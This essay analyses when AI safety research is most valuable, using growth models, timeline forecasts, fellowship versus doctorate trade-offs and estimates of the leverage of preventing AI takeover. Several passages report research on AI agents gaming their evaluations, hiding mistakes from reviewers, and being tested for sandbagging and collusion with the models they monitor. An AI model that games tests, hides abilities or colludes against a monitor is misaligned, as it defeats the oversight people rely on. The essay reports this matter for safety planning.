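A year of research can make later researchers more effective or bring more of them into the field, as well as producing its own results. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, describes four ways this can happen: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. He guessed that specific research could be worth ten times as much if done later, but thought it quite plausible that work on course setting and growth would be worth ten times as much if done early.

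### Course setting and self-improvement

Course setting means finding that a field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. The gain depends on how much work is left to redirect. Suppose 600 people work in a field, and someone spends a year finding a change of direction that makes everyone's research 1 per cent more valuable. If the deadline comes two years later, the change adds the equivalent of 12 research-years. If it comes ten years later, the change adds 60, but it would add only 36 if the same person had started four years later. These figures assume that people follow the advice, and getting them to do so is usually the hard part.

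Course setting can also justify some early research on specific problems. Ord accepts that people may need such research to find out whether a risk is real and which parts of it deserve attention.

Self-improvement covers anything that lastingly raises what a person or organisation can do and takes little effort to maintain. Ord's examples include a degree, better time management and political influence. It pays off only if enough time remains to use the new ability. If training takes *c* years and raises output by a fraction *g*, it is worthwhile when the time remaining at the start, *T*, satisfies

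*T* > *c* × (1 + *g*) ÷ *g*.

A year of training that raises later output by 20 per cent increases total output only if the deadline is more than six years away. If it raises later output by 50 per cent, the deadline needs to be more than three years away.

### Growth and its limits

Early work can also increase the amount of later work. Money invested at a real return of a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour much faster because recruits go on to recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could very well produce a hundred hours of later work.

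At the recent growth rate of technical safety research, about a quarter each year, a hundredfold return takes about two decades. That return was a reasonable hope in 2014, when Ord thought most of the risk from AI was more than two decades away, but it is much less plausible to someone who expects the deadline around 2030.

Growth also slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. The table shows how many extra research-years a field of 600 people would gain from being one year further along, if it grows 25% a year. In one column the field grows without limit, and in the other it stops growing at 2,000 people.

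| Years until the deadline | Extra research-years, no limit | Extra research-years, limit of 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 340 | 340 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 51,000 | 1,400 |

The head start keeps producing more each year if growth has no limit, but if there is a limit, the field that started later catches up after about six years and the head start adds nothing after that. Ord suggests treating growth that will plateau for a long time as a kind of self-improvement. An organisation that goes from raising $10,000 a year to $1,000,000 a year has made a large and lasting gain, but the gain no longer compounds. The same limit applies to the argument that growing fields justify a 20 per cent discount rate.

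Fast growth has costs of its own. Ord warns that it can change a movement's values or make the movement more likely to collapse.

A funder also has to avoid counting growth twice. In the grant example, the three research-years in 2034 are already the return on recruiting students. Growth adds to their value only if those students recruit others.

### Work that must happen in order

Serial depth is the number of steps that have to follow one another. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. If research has many such steps, people may need to start early, because adding researchers later would not let them do all the steps at once. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

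Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, makes a stronger case for early work. He accepts that some safety work has to wait until people are building the dangerous systems, and that researchers will know more by then. But he argues that they will also be in a hurry, and that hiring a hundred times as many people will not make them a hundred times faster. New concepts can take years to work out, and a counterintuitive idea may take years more to win broad agreement. Supporting tools take time to design and debug. Rapid hiring also brings in people who are less able or who need training first.

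Suppose a project has four steps of 18 months each, or six years in total. To finish by the end of 2033, it has to start by the end of 2027. Adding staff in 2032 could not make up for a later start, but AI could if it made each step faster. If the last three steps went three times as fast, they would take a total of 18 months, and the whole project would take three years.

Some steps will not speed up that much. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a 2025 post from a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, lists several. Improving physical security and changing how a company's staff behave can each take months or years. A safety method that needs a large share of a company's computing power may also need a lot of internal persuasion. Starting early is most valuable for work like this, because extra AI labour would shorten it the least.

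### Adding to AI labour or multiplying it

How much early human research matters after automation depends on how it combines with AI labour. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, compares two simple models. If *H* is human work and *A* is AI work, then

additive model: total = *H* + *A*

multiplicative model: total = *H* × *A*.

In the additive model, a problem needs a certain amount of research and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge what AI systems do, so the better they understand a problem, the more useful research they get from the same AI labour.

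Suppose people do 10 units of work and AI does 1,000. In the additive model, one more human unit raises the total from 1,010 to 1,011, or by 0.1 per cent. In the multiplicative model, it raises the total from 10,000 to 11,000, or by 10 per cent.

Obviation comes from the additive model. In the multiplicative model with logarithmic returns, there is no obviation, because an eleventh human unit adds 10 per cent to the total whether AI supplies one unit or a million. The truth could easily lie in between. For example, if the total is *H*^0.3 × *A*, the eleventh human unit adds 2.9 per cent. Under logarithmic returns, that unit is worth 30 per cent of what it would have been worth without AI, compared with 1 per cent in the additive model.

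The multiplicative model favours early research only if the understanding it produces is available when AI systems start doing research. If AI systems do most of their research between 2029 and 2033, work done in 2027 could improve all of it, while students who start in 2034 would be too late to help.

One commenter on the post doubted that human supervision would limit progress for long. He thought the bigger problem would be that companies could not safely use their most powerful models. He argued that better ways to monitor and restrain those models would help with every research problem, unlike expertise in a single problem. Another participant replied that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to know whether a method makes a model safe to use, and that learning to do so would take fundamental research. The first commenter thought that asking how worried the safety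 team is about each plan would be enough to compare them.

If the commenter is right, early expertise is worth much less, but still more than in the additive model. Suppose human understanding limits only the first tenth of the AI work. One more human unit then adds about 10 per cent to that tenth, or roughly 1 per cent overall. Early progress may also matter more than the same amount of progress later, because it could determine whether the later stages are safe.

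### What automated researchers gain from people

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Teams of Claude agents looked for training methods that would make small language models less prone to failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Separately, 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience, contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas and 30 runs in which they chose their own direction.

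This is evidence against the multiplicative model, at least for problems with a clear score. But the agents in both sets of runs had read the same published research, which seems to have helped. In a separate test on sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one with the literature review, and 20.7 per cent without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. In the main sycophancy experiment, 98 per cent of the methods the agents tried followed an approach from a 2023 paper. Past human research may therefore have multiplied the agents' work even though new human direction did not.

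*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which nine copies of Claude beat two human researchers, found that the agents improved faster and finished higher when each began with a different, loosely described direction. Agents without one soon converged on a few similar approaches. The agents did worse when given detailed instructions or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Chen and colleagues' later study found no benefit from giving five agents different human ideas, but it used a newer model and different problems, either of which could explain the disagreement.

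In both experiments, the agents could use scores to check whether they were succeeding. Much safety research has no such scores, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep making the most important judgements in that research during the early stages of automation. Someone has to decide whether a result will hold outside the experiment, and whether the evidence as a whole is strong enough to release a model. A researcher who understands the problem better could make a large amount of AI work more useful.

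Poor judgement multiplies too. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training agents to win human approval leaves mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. The agents' studies may also share a hidden flaw, so a hundred studies that agree could be only slightly better evidence than one. Training more supervisors would not fix this if they all have the same blind spots, so early research on how to check and combine AI-written results may be worth more.

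### Preparing for automated research

A participant in the discussion of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests working now on problems that a few years of effort could make easy to automate. For example, instead of the vague question of whether an AI system is honest, Chen and colleagues used the narrower question of whether the model, under pressure, states something it knows to be false. Researchers had already built tests for this, and with those tests AI agents closed 82 per cent of the gap to a perfect score within two days.

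Good tests take skill to build. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests, so they gave the agents three to five tests for each failure. Wen and colleagues' agents repeatedly looked for ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so it could score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about. The researchers had predicted none of the cheating methods. They now think the main obstacle to alignment research is designing evaluations, since agents can already propose and test ideas.

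*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* also recommends preparing research proposals for AI agents to carry out later, even if that means running fewer experiments now. Specific ideas written in advance did not help in the two Anthropic experiments. That gives some reason to doubt this advice for problems where results can be scored, but the case for preparing tests is stronger.

The post also distinguishes two kinds of automation. In research automation, AI systems choose the ideas as well as testing them. In pipeline automation, they only carry out steps that people have already designed, such as searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. The author thought much of this second kind was possible in 2025. The aim is to have the pipeline ready when a new model comes out. For example, a team might prepare tests of whether the model hides its abilities or would collude with a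 model it is supposed to monitor. If the model passes, the team can use it as a monitor straight away to help make the next model safer.

The author expects AI systems as good as top researchers to replace almost all of this preparation, so its main benefit is a head start of a few months or years. This makes the preparation most valuable fairly soon before automation. A pipeline built in 2027 could be very useful if AI takes over most research in 2029, but it would probably be obsolete if that happened in 2040.

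### Unfinished theory

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an April 2025 post, argues that theoretical research that would take people decades to finish can be worth starting even if AI will soon be dangerous, because AI systems could continue it. People can direct AI better along a line of research they already partly understand, so even a very incomplete theory of how an ideal agent should make decisions could help them tell AI systems what to develop. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

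This works only if someone has AI systems continue the research. One commenter thought the leaders of AI companies would decide whether that happens, so theorists should make their work credible to those leaders. Another replied that outside researchers could pay to use models nearly as good as the best. The first commenter answered that companies would probably keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it.

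The AI systems must also be trustworthy enough for work in which mistakes are hard to spot, and the theory must be heading in a useful direction. A flawed theory could lead AI researchers to build on bad ideas. If each of these three conditions independently has an even chance of holding, the research keeps an eighth of its value. That is close to one commenter's guess that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful.

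The post's title is too strong, but its argument still matters. If a theory needs 20 more years of human work and the deadline is five years away, it is worthless unless AI can continue it. If it kept an eighth of its value, it would be a good choice for someone whose best theoretical project is more than eight times as valuable as their best short-term one. The sycophancy experiment shows that AI agents will build on published research, but that research was a finished method with tests to measure success, and unfinished theory usually has neither.

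### A fellowship or a doctorate

Funders can choose how much time to spend training new researchers. The MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and some fellows continue for an extension. Someone who applies at the end of 2026 might be doing independent research by mid-2028, allowing time for the application process, the fellowship and an extension.

There is some evidence that fellows produce research this quickly. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75 per cent of the extension's scholars published their results in some form, and that 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the programme. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 33 and 40 per cent of respondents in the two newest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 64 to 83 per cent in the four cohorts before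 those.

These results probably overstate the fellowship's effect, because successful alumni are more likely to answer a survey and many fellows were already close to doing research. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made around 120 offers.

A doctorate takes much longer. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the programme for 2024 graduates. The wait to begin can add most of a year, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. At that pace, a student who applies now and starts in September 2027 would finish around mid-2033, about five years after the fellow begins independent work.

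Suppose both then work until the deadline, and the hazard rate is constant. Ignoring research during the doctorate, the graduate has to be

2^(5 ÷ median years to the deadline)

times as productive as the fellow for the two options to be equally valuable. If the median is 12 years away, as in Ord's forecast for transformative AI, that is about 1.3 times. If it is four years away, the figure is 2.4, and if it is two years away, 5.7. Doctoral students also do research before they graduate, which lowers these figures somewhat.

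People disagree about whether a doctorate raises productivity that much. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research. That skill also matters most in the multiplicative model, because research leads would direct AI agents. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* counters that a doctorate commits people for three to seven years and that machine learning employers care more about good work than degrees.

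Greenblatt forecasts a 50 per cent chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by March 2031, more than two years before the graduate finishes. If that happens, a research lead may have little left to direct.

The fellowship also leaves more time to grow the field, since a fellow who starts work in 2028 can recruit and mentor others for five years before the doctoral student graduates. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who runs Apollo Research, says his organisation almost certainly would not exist without MATS. But this is a favourable example chosen for an advertisement, and most fellows do not found organisations.

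### Growth or research in the past decade

In a 2014 essay, Ord recommended putting more effort into growth and course setting over the next decade and leaving more of the specific research for later. Toby Tremlett drew attention to the essay again on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. He asked whether the community, which works on several causes besides AI, should have invested more in growth over the past decade at the expense of research.

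One reader, Mjreard, argued that it should have. He thought the community still lacked the talent and influence needed to solve big problems, and that people had repeatedly diverted energy and money from efforts that were producing growth. He wasn't very confident, because the past decade had also been a marked success. Clara Torres Latorre said she based her answer largely on her view that people with short AI timelines dominate the discussion more than their forecasts deserve.

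Growth and research also overlap more than the question implies. In 2014, a reader of the original essay pointed out that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk about it. Ord said that a movement would struggle to survive if its work stayed too abstract for long, and that early research could give the subject the academic credibility it needed to grow.

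Some long-term projects have grown enormously. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But people remember the fields that grew, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

Even if more recruitment would have been better in 2016, it may not be better now. At 25% annual growth, effort that went into growth in 2016 would have multiplied about ninefold by 2026. The same effort today would not quite double in three years.

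## Diminishing returns and which timelines to plan for

Under logarithmic returns, a research-year matters most in futures where the deadline comes soon, because people will have done little other work by then. Only early research can help in those futures, so it has an advantage beyond its better chance of being done in time.

### Total effort before the deadline

Within any one future, a research-year adds the same value whether it is done early or late. Someone who joins a field while it is small can take the best open problem, but if they had stayed away, the next researcher would have taken it, the one after that would have taken the second best, and so on. The field would have lost only the least promising project that anyone reached before the deadline. It loses the same project if the missing research-year is a late one.

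Let R(*D*) be the total number of research-years done before a deadline *D*. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of R(*D*), one more research-year before *D* raises it by an amount proportional to 1 ÷ R(*D*), whenever that research-year happens. A common rule for comparing causes multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that this rule also gives logarithmic returns if importance and tractability stay constant as resources grow.

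Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at the end of 2028 or the end of 2036, and research takes less than a year to reach users. The field has done about 4,000 research-years so far. If it grows 21 per cent a year, it will have done about 5,900 by the end of 2028 and 27,000 by the end of 2036. An extra research-year is therefore worth about 4.6 times as much if the deadline is the earlier one. Counting its value with the later deadline as 1, the expected values are

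research-year in 2027: 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.8

research-year in 2034: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The date weight for 2034 is 0.5 ÷ 2.8, or 0.18. It would be 0.5 if we counted only the chance of being too late. In the grant example, the lower weight reduces the value of the students' three research-years in 2034 from 1.5 of today's research-years to 0.54, so the funder should pay the experienced researcher instead.

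With many possible deadlines, the value of a research-year done in year *t*, with a payoff lag of *L* years, is proportional to

the sum of P(*D*) ÷ R(*D*) over every deadline *D* ≥ *t* + *L*,

where P(*D*) is the chance that the deadline falls in year *D*. If the hazard rate *h* is constant and total effort grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, this simplifies to

date weight = ((1 − *h*) ÷ (1 + *g*))ᵗ.

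If the median deadline is 12 years away, the hazard rate is 5.6 per cent a year. Combined with 21 per cent growth, this means research loses 22 per cent of its value with each year of delay, so the weight for 2034 is 0.14. With the hazard rate alone, the weight would be 0.63.

That rate is close to the Center for AI Safety's 20 per cent, and most of it comes from growth, as the Center's modellers thought. Their argument works only because the deadline is uncertain.

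The result is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve for GiveWell's grants. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives the formula for that curve, on which marginal value is proportional to 1 ÷ R^0.375. With the same growth and 12-year median, it gives 2034 a weight of 0.36, so the three later research-years are worth slightly more than one today.

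The weight for 2034 also depends on how much past work remains useful. If none of the first 4,000 research-years were still useful, the totals in the two-deadline example would be about 1,900 and 23,000, and the weight would drop from 0.18 to about 0.08.

Early research loses its advantage if a short deadline leaves no chance of success. A Global Priorities Project post points out that returns may not be even roughly logarithmic if part of a problem is a long, predictable task. Suppose safety needs at least 10,000 research-years of such work. Neither of the two research-years could then help with a 2028 deadline, and both would count equally towards the 2036 deadline, so the date weight would be one.

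### How fast the field is growing

The growth rate of 21 per cent comes from the 2025 count of safety researchers, which included about 600 technical staff and 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The total of 1,100 is up from an estimated 400 in 2022. The number of technical organisations grew slightly faster than their staff, at 24 per cent a year.

The true growth rate for technical staff is probably higher. The count uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. This overstates the size of the field in early years and makes growth look slower. The model's figure for 2015 is about 50 people, while one reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30. The doubling between the 2022 and 2025 estimates implies growth of about 26 per cent a year, but the two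 estimates used different methods.

The count also leaves out many safety researchers at universities or in organisations without "safety" in their description, but this would not change the date weight if the count missed the same proportion every year.

Growth may have sped up in 2026. Research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes that year, about twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. Many of them will not find research jobs, because organisations hire very selectively and lack senior researchers to supervise them. The number of trained newcomers could therefore grow much faster than the amount of research.

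With a 12-year median, growth of 30 per cent a year would give 2034 a weight of 0.08, and growth of 10 per cent would give 0.29. Even at the lower rate, the three research-years in the grant example would be worth slightly less than one done today. A field cannot keep growing at 30 per cent for decades, so the constant-growth formula probably exaggerates the total for distant deadlines, although large amounts of AI research would raise the actual total.

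### Should research aim at early or late AI?

A researcher also has to choose which future to prepare for. Someone who expects AI soon might work on the systems that companies use now, while someone who expects it much later might look for principles that would apply to any system. In his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt compared these choices using two periods in which roughly human-level AI might arrive, "soon" (within 20 years) and "later" (in 20 to 70 years).

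His first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do. The value of work aimed at early AI, divided by the value of work aimed at late AI, is

(*p*soon ÷ *p*later) × (*n*soon ÷ *n*later) × (*r*later ÷ *r*soon).

Here *p* is the chance of each future, *n* is how relevant present work is likely to be in it, and *r* is the total relevant work people will do before they need the solution. The last ratio is inverted because extra work is worth less when the total is larger.

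Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers:

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon ÷ chance of AI later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work if AI comes soon ÷ relevance if later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work if AI comes later ÷ total work if soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Past work on the later problem ÷ past work on the soon problem | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

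With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as work aimed at late AI, even though the researchers thought late AI was more than four times as likely.

The second model makes nearly the opposite assumption, that each field grows exponentially and that its growth depends on the work already done. Work that makes a field 1 per cent larger today leaves it 1 per cent larger ever after. Under logarithmic returns, a permanent 1 per cent increase raises the chance of success by the same amount whether the deadline is near or far. Future crowding therefore drops out, and only the amount of past work matters:

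(*p*soon ÷ *p*later) × (*h*later ÷ *h*soon),

where *h* is now the past work on each problem, not the hazard rate. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at late AI is worth about one and a half times as much.

Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second model assumes that growth never levels off and that nothing outside the field drives it. He thought both assumptions were unrealistic and too favourable to late AI.

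Five to eight guesses from one institute are very weak evidence, and they disagree widely. Only the eight estimates of the first ratio followed a discussion. The first model gives 0.12 using the lowest estimate for every ratio and 153 using the highest. Perhaps nobody held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He concluded that the two kinds of work were probably of similar value, with neither several orders of magnitude better, and that the models weakly supported more attention to early AI.

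More than half of his "soon" period has now passed, so the models' dates need updating. Ord's broad forecast gives about a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI in the five years from March 2026 and a 30 per cent chance in the seven years after that. The midpoints of these periods are six years apart, and at 21 per cent annual growth, total effort would be about 3.1 times as large at the later midpoint. If present work is equally relevant to both periods, the first model gives a ratio of (0.2 ÷ 0.3) × 3.1, or about 2.1, in favour of the earlier period. With Cotton-Barratt's relevance ratio of 1.5, this rises to 3.1.

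Both results assume that researchers have not already concentrated on the earlier period. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought people might avoid work on early AI because it would probably look like a waste of time afterwards. If the chance of early AI was 1 per cent, someone who spent 20 years preparing for it would look foolish 99 times in 100. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk now hedge strongly towards early AI and may even be betting on it. If they do three times as much work for the earlier period as they would under an even split, this crowding could cancel the whole advantage.

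### Splitting work between two deadlines

A researcher can prepare for a later deadline after an earlier one has passed, but can no longer prepare for the earlier one. Suppose 600 people work for five years before one possible deadline, and for another five if AI does not arrive then, which gives 3,000 research-years in each period. Suppose also, for simplicity, that work for one deadline is useless for the other.

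If returns are logarithmic, each deadline should get effort in proportion to its probability. If the two deadlines are equally likely, each should get 3,000 research-years. Everyone should therefore spend the first five years on the early deadline and turn to the late one only if the early one passes. A funder who thought the odds were even and split the first five years equally would give the late deadline 4,500 research-years and the early one 1,500.

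If the early deadline has only a 20 per cent chance, it should get a fifth of the 6,000 research-years, or 1,200. That is still 40 per cent of the work done in the first five years. If the field doubles for the second five years, that share rises to 60 per cent, because more people will be available later to prepare for the late deadline.

Real projects don't divide this neatly. Some preparation for a late deadline has to start early because it involves many steps or depends on growth. Forethought warns that delaying such work sometimes has a downside. Direct work on early AI also trains researchers who can move to other problems if AI takes longer than expected.

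### The value of preventing a takeover

The analysis so far has assumed that preventing a catastrophe is worth the same whenever AI arrives. In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that this is a mistake, because stopping an AI takeover achieves more if the world would then go on to do well than if a dictator would soon take control.

They compare three dates for full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They set aside how likely each one is and estimate only the leverage that work would have in each. For work on preventing takeover,

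impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

For work on making the future better,

impact = improvement in the future's value × chance of avoiding a takeover.

To compare how good the future would be after each date, they estimate the chances of meeting four conditions. The first is avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. The others are avoiding catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, having enough people in power with good enough values, and avoiding serious failures in how people reflect on their values or reconcile them. They multiply these chances to estimate the value of the future, on a scale where a near-best future counts as 1.

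| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
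| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rate the future as most valuable if automation comes around 2035. Compared with automation in 2027, the future is about 30 per cent better on Taylor's numbers and 55 per cent better on MacAskill's, which they summarise as 30 to 50 per cent. The note gives 0.14 as the product of Taylor's percentages for 2045, but they multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 to about 75 per cent and doesn't change the ranking.

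In Taylor's first row, which assumes automation in 2027, she gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and puts the chance of a coup at 22 per cent if it does. That contributes about 19 percentage points to the risk of extreme concentration of power. She gives China a 10 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage, with a 50 per cent chance of the same outcome if it does, which adds 5 more points. By 2035 she expects the risk of an American coup to be much lower, because AI would improve more slowly and institutions would be better prepared. By 2045 she considers a Chinese advantage the larger danger.

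Taylor says her numbers in every row except the first are guesses that she can't fully explain, and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his figures for the last hurdle. Both began by expecting longer timelines to lead to better futures, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. They also disagree about how valuable the future is, with Taylor's estimate four or five times MacAskill's in every scenario.

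Their estimate means that someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if automation came in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came in 2027 to have the same impact. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well can plausibly do that. Under logarithmic returns, this isn't a demanding condition, because total effort has to grow by only 30 to 55 per cent to cancel the later date's advantage. At the recent growth rate, that takes about 1.4 to 2.3 years. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, effort would grow about 4.6-fold.

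That calculation overstates what most people can do about the 2027 scenario now. MacAskill and Taylor wrote when it was almost two years away, and at the end of 2026 it is only one year away. A project that takes two years to have an effect would come too late to help in that scenario, however few people are working on the problem.

### Why funders may prefer later dates

MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work on preventing takeover has the most leverage if automation is 2 to 10 years away. Direct work does best towards the short end of that range, and funding towards the long end.

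Money is harder to use well on short timelines. If automation comes by the end of 2027, probably no one could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then, because it takes time to build new organisations and train researchers. On longer timelines, funders can expand gradually. There may also be a longer period in which AI systems can do good research under human control, and funders could then pay to run many more of these systems without having to find and train each one.

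Resources can also grow while funders wait, but past growth has been less reliable than the average suggests. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. In a footnote, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of their note, bases this range on committed money, which rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. But $16.5 billion of the 2021 total, more than a third, came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. A funder who had counted on that money for later work would have lost it within days.

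MacAskill and Taylor argue that work on improving the future has the most leverage if automation is at least ten years away. They expect a better chance of avoiding AI takeover on longer timelines, since the safety field will be larger, people will know more, and AI will probably improve more slowly around the time of automation. Slower progress matters because people hope to use weaker AI systems they trust to check stronger ones, which is harder when each system is far more capable than the last.

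There are two reasons to doubt this. First, today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values, and later systems might learn differently. Second, the safety community has close ties to the companies that now lead AI development, and it could lose much of its influence if governments take over development or Chinese companies move ahead. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether people could improve the future by more or less on longer timelines, so they prefer longer timelines mainly for the better chance of survival.

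### The case for planning around short timelines

One reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines accepted much of his argument but concluded that most people should focus on short ones. The reply's author put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five.

Part of the reasoning was that a world that has changed less is easier to plan for. Ord's own description of 2035 supports this. By then the United States will be in its third presidential term from now, other companies may lead AI development, and China may make its own advanced chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. Someone who prepares for 2028 can study the companies, officials and systems that are likely to matter.

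The reply also argued that short timelines are riskier, and that most work does more good in riskier futures. Suppose AI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving very soon, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 75 per cent chance of arriving later, with a 5 per cent risk. The overall risk is about 11 per cent, and two thirds of it comes from early arrival. A person who wants to prevent the most likely catastrophe should therefore prepare for early AI.

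But high risk is a reason to focus on a timeline only to the extent that extra work can reduce that risk. If the risk is high because nobody has time to do anything about it, that is no reason to focus on the timeline. The argument works best for people who can act quickly, such as staff at AI companies and government officials who already handle AI policy.

Another reason to prepare for early AI is that it leaves time to change plans. A researcher who plans for 2028 can make a new plan if AI is slower than expected, but one who plans for 2040 won't have time to if AI arrives in 2028. The reply's author also expected work for short timelines to remain useful on long ones more often than the reverse, though this judgement was based on experience, not measurements. Research on current language models would be an exception if developers moved to a very different kind of AI.

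Some people who expect early AI would rather delay it than prepare for it. Another reader of Ord's essay thought there was relatively too much work on alignment and too little on lengthening timelines. Under logarithmic returns, a delay could be valuable. If the deadline moved from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029, the field would gain about 1,200 research-years. A small group with a 1 per cent chance of causing that delay would add an expected 12 research-years, assuming the field kept working at its normal pace and the delay did no harm.

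### The case for planning around long timelines

Many people who want to work on AI safety are young and will be able to do much more in ten years than now. Someone at the start of a policy career may have almost no influence if the important decisions come in 2028, but could be a senior official by 2036. If that person expects to have ten times as much influence by then, it could be better to plan for the later decisions, even if they are less likely to matter and more people will be working on them.

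People with identical forecasts can therefore reasonably make different plans. An experienced researcher at an AI company may do the most good by assuming that AI will come soon, while a secondary school student may do the most good by assuming that it won't. A community that advised everyone to plan for its median date would waste the advantages that each of them has.

Politics can also be a reason to plan for later dates. Someone who thinks the present US administration is unlikely to accept strong safety rules might prepare proposals for the next one. International agreements may take years to negotiate, and some cannot begin until others are in place.

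Pessimists have their own reason to plan for long timelines, which people in the field call "playing to your outs". A card player who can win only if a particular card turns up should play as though it will. Someone who thinks early AI would almost certainly end in disaster might likewise work only on futures where AI comes later and people have a real chance of avoiding disaster. This argument assumes that returns follow an S-shaped curve rather than a logarithmic one, so extra effort does little when success is almost out of reach.

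A pessimist may give up too easily on planning for early AI. If the chance of success is 2 per cent when AI comes early and a project could raise it to 4, the gain is as large as raising it from 50 to 52 per cent in a future where AI comes later. The low starting point matters only if it makes those two percentage points harder to gain.

The advice that funders should plan for later dates strengthens the case for giving the grant to the students less than it first appears to. MacAskill and Taylor suggest that funders plan for automation around 2035, but the students would start independent research only about a year before then. A ten-week fellowship that produced a new researcher by mid-2028 would leave more than seven years for research before that date.

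## Combining the forces into a weight for each year

Lateness, lost relevance, better tools, growth and crowding all change the value of a research-year, and a funder has to account for them together. The closest existing answers come from models used to plan a whole schedule of spending. These models measure dollars instead of research-years, and their recommended spending rates can differ several-fold.

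### Cook and Corlouer's spending schedule

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With their central estimates filled in, the main equations are

yearly change in money = investment growth − research spending − influence spending

yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

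yearly change in influence = *c* × (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence.

The exponents on spending create diminishing returns within each year, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23 per cent more research. Money starts at $4 billion and grows by 20 per cent a year at first, with growth slowing towards 8.5 per cent. The factor *c* falls as more people compete to influence AI developers, until influence costs 50 times as much as it did in 2015.

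Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of it:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*l* × (preparedness − midpoint))),

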